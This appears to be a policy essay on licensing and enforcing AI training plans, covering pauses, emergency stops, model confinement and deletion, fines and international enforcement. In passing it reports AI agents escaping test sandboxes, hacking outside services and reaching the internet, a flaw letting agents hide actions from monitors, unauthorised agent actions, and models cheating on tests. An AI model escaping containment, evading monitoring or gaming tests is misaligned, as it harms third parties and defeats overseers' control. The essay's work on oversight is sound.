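OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can halt a frontier run for weeks without ruining it, at least for RL. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

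On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it gave an update two weeks later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers this second pause.

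| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied | Restored a restricted way to run code, then assessed each workload separately |
| RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and expanded monitoring |
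| Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Had teams of AI agents try to escape, then fixed the flaws they found |

OpenAI described the run in the third row as "planned" in August and "restarted" in September, so it is unclear how much training had happened before the hold. This makes the row weaker evidence than it looks, because delaying a run is easier than interrupting one. The other pauses did interrupt work in progress, but all of these examples concern RL and model use, so they provide little evidence about stopping a large pretraining run.

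OpenAI made all these decisions itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI named the kinds of evidence it wanted before restarting the large RL run, but published no pass mark. A regulator that suspends a run should state at the outset which tests the developer must pass and how many attempts the developer gets.

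The regulator would also need to check the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these vulnerabilities to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

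OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the July attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's new monitoring is a continuing cost, and the company estimates that it uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. In the illustrative plan, generating attempts during RL takes about 52 days. Monitoring at that rate, on the same chips and at the same efficiency, would add about ten days and $10 million.

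OpenAI also sees a competitive disadvantage in delaying. According to InfoCom, it complained that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A licence that bound every developer would reduce that disadvantage. Investors don't necessarily punish delay, either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its own delay, according to WPXI. But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and Amodei announced the delay in a long essay on regulation, so the rise could have had other causes.

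### An emergency rule

Nuclear operators and doctors may depart from an approved plan to deal with an immediate danger. An equivalent rule for training could read:

> The licensee may stop a run, isolate it or return to an earlier checkpoint at any time without permission. It may also make any change necessary to remove an immediate hazard to people or to the model's containment, and shall tell the regulator within one hour. Such a change may only restrict the model's access, remove data or tasks, or add monitoring. The licensee shall preserve the weights and logs from before it acted. It shall not continue in a new direction until the regulator agrees.

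Stopping a run must carry no penalty, even if the alarm turns out to be false, or engineers will hesitate when they need to act quickly. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. In that hour, the illustrative model would generate about 12 billion tokens. For the most serious alerts, a licence could require software to stop the run immediately and let people decide afterwards whether to restart it.

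A developer also needs the technical means to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Emergency changes are limited in what they may do, which prevents developers from using them to avoid review. Microsoft AI's fixes for cheating would qualify, because they restricted network access and hid the tests from the model. Marin's architecture change would not, because the unstable training it repaired threatened the project's budget but put nobody in danger. That kind of repair belongs on the list of variants approved in advance.

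Some changes that seem protective would also fail the test. If a model wrote in its reasoning that it planned to attack a server, an engineer might want to penalise such reasoning immediately, but that would break the commitment not to show graders the model's reasoning. Extra safety training should also wait for approval, because it can distort later capability tests.

Restarting a run can need approval even when the plan hasn't changed. Suppose the safety case assumes that the sandbox will contain the model, and the model escapes through a badly configured server. The developer can repair the server immediately, but it no longer has good grounds for trusting the rest of the sandbox. The Tribune reported that when OpenAI tested its defences after the September incident, its agents found further flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. A developer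 that had fixed only the original error would have restarted with those flaws still in place.

### Matching the response to the deviation

After a deviation, the regulator should decide what to do with the model based on the danger it poses, and how to treat the developer based on its conduct. These decisions should be separate because an honest accident may produce a model that nobody should use, while a developer may deliberately falsify a log entry about something harmless. The responses below concern the model.

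| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the fault and record it | The safety case clearly still holds | A wrong setting raises code to 27 per cent of one day's data |
| Re-evaluate the model | Its abilities may exceed the forecast | RL compute ends 40 per cent above the plan |
| Suspend the run | More training could cause harm or make the model more dangerous | Engineers find that RL tasks have been reaching an unlisted website |
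| Confine the weights | The model may be dangerous, but the evidence is incomplete | The model has trained on five times its allowance of biological sequences |
| Delete the model | The developer can't make or keep it acceptably safe | Tests confirm a dangerous ability that the developer can't remove or contain |

Confinement means keeping the weights encrypted on named machines, with no use except testing. The regulator could hold part of the key, so that the developer couldn't run the model alone. Confinement gives investigators time and preserves their evidence. But it also leaves a possibly dangerous model in existence, which thieves could still try to steal, so a confinement order should have an end date.

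### A model already trained off-plan

The last two responses matter most when the regulator discovers a deviation after training has finished. By then the developer has spent the money, and the model may be useful and apparently harmless. Passing tests can't prove that it has no hidden dangerous ability, and if the regulator approved every such model that passed, developers would learn that it was quicker to train first and seek approval later. Deleting every such model would destroy some that are safe and valuable, and would give developers a strong reason to hide their mistakes.

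After a breach, the developer can sometimes return to the last checkpoint that complied with the plan. If it added forbidden data only in a final cooldown of 1 trillion tokens, repeating that stage properly would take less than three days and cost about $2.5 million. If it added the data at the start, it would have to repeat all of pretraining, at a cost of $75 million. Frequent checks therefore make breaches both more likely to be detected and cheaper to remedy.

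If no compliant checkpoint exists, the regulator should confine the model and require a new safety case, with the burden of proof on the developer. It should impose any penalty separately, so that developers are never better off getting approval afterwards than asking first.

US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models, though for different reasons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that the photo-storage company Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had 90 days to delete the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures, and had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

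In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over a diet app that collected children's information without their parents' permission. It agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the information and destroy any algorithms derived from it. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case over facial recognition in its shops. It had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

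These orders establish that a US agency can treat a model as the product of a violation and require its destruction, without showing that the model itself is dangerous. But they all came from settlements, and the systems were far less valuable than a frontier model. A frontier developer would probably fight such an order in court. The regulator should confine the model until any appeal is over, because deletion is irreversible.

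The order should also cover every model that learned from the forbidden one, through distillation or by taking over its RL gains. Sworn statements and the training record can help trace these models, but they can't prove that nobody kept a copy. If the developer has already published the weights, deletion is no longer possible.

### Making breaches costly and reports cheap

Suppose a developer skips a 30-day review and saves $28.8 million. If it can keep that gain even when the regulator catches it, deterrence requires:

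chance of detection × fine > gain

With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $115.2 million. If the regulator also takes away the gain, for example by ordering the developer to repeat the work, a fine of $86.4 million is enough. Better inspection lowers both figures.

The EU already has fines on this scale. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million. Below €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which is less than this hypothetical developer saves by skipping one review. The fines apply to breaches of the AI Act, such as withholding documents or refusing access to a model, not to departures from a training plan.

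Even €900 million might be too little if breaking the rules put a developer first in an important market. If the lead were worth $1 billion and the chance of detection were 25 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the breach. A regulator would need other penalties for serious cases, such as refusing the developer's next licence or prosecuting managers who knowingly filed false records.

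Heavy penalties can discourage honest reporting, though. For example, engineers might discover an accidental deviation. If they report it, the run stops for ten days of tests at a cost of $9.6 million, and a full fine of $115.2 million would bring the total to $124.8 million. If they hide it, they face a 25 per cent chance of the same fine, an expected cost of $28.8 million. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if the regulator waives most of the fine.

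A US pilot who reports a violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the act was deliberate or criminal. An AI regulator could similarly waive the fine for a developer that reported an accidental deviation within, say, three days of discovering it and handed over the complete record. The waiver should never exempt the model from tests or confinement.

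The deadline has to run from when the developer discovers the deviation, which may be long after it happened. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The licence should also require regular searches for deviations, and penalise a failure to carry them out, so that a developer doesn't benefit from not looking.

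Deliberate breaches call for a different response, such as rewarding whistleblowers. Competition authorities often grant immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, which works because every member fears that another will confess first. The people who know about a concealed training change mostly work for the same company. Rewards could create a similar race among them, and give managers a reason to report before an employee does.

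### When the breach is in another country

An international agency can usually inspect and report, but it has no police to shut down a data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement in September 2005, but the UN Security Council did not impose its first sanctions until December 2006. That fifteen-month gap is several times as long as the illustrative training run, so the state where the chips are would have to act first.

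The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would rely mostly on states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification under an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. National intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would help find undeclared chips. If a country refused to cooperate, members could impose economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and the materials for making them, and could disrupt a project if necessary. Countries that joined would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

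These measures suit a large forbidden run better than a breach of one condition. No government is likely to impose sanctions because a foreign company used too much code in its training data. An agreement could instead require the company's home state to suspend the run and tell the other states how it had resolved the breach, and reserve sanctions for a state that refused. Enforcement would be hardest against the two founding powers, since neither could easily force the other to comply. The draft supports independent checks by both, so each could at least find out what the other was doing and decide how to respond.

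Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and a log of changes would be especially useful to a competitor. A rival that saw a request to double RL compute because test scores were still rising would learn that more RL was worth the money. A request to repair an unstable model would reveal which design had failed and what might fix it. A rival that heard about a suspension would know it had time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

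Companies can also use disclosures against each other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that after OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. If every honest report gives a competitor publicity material, developers will report less.

The full request should therefore go only to the developer's home regulator. Foreign governments could receive the hash of each new version of the plan, the type of condition it changes and the regulator's decision. If they later suspected that the developer had broken the agreement, their inspectors could examine the plan itself under supervision and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The public could see a summary after the model's release, with earlier notice of any incident that had put outsiders at risk.
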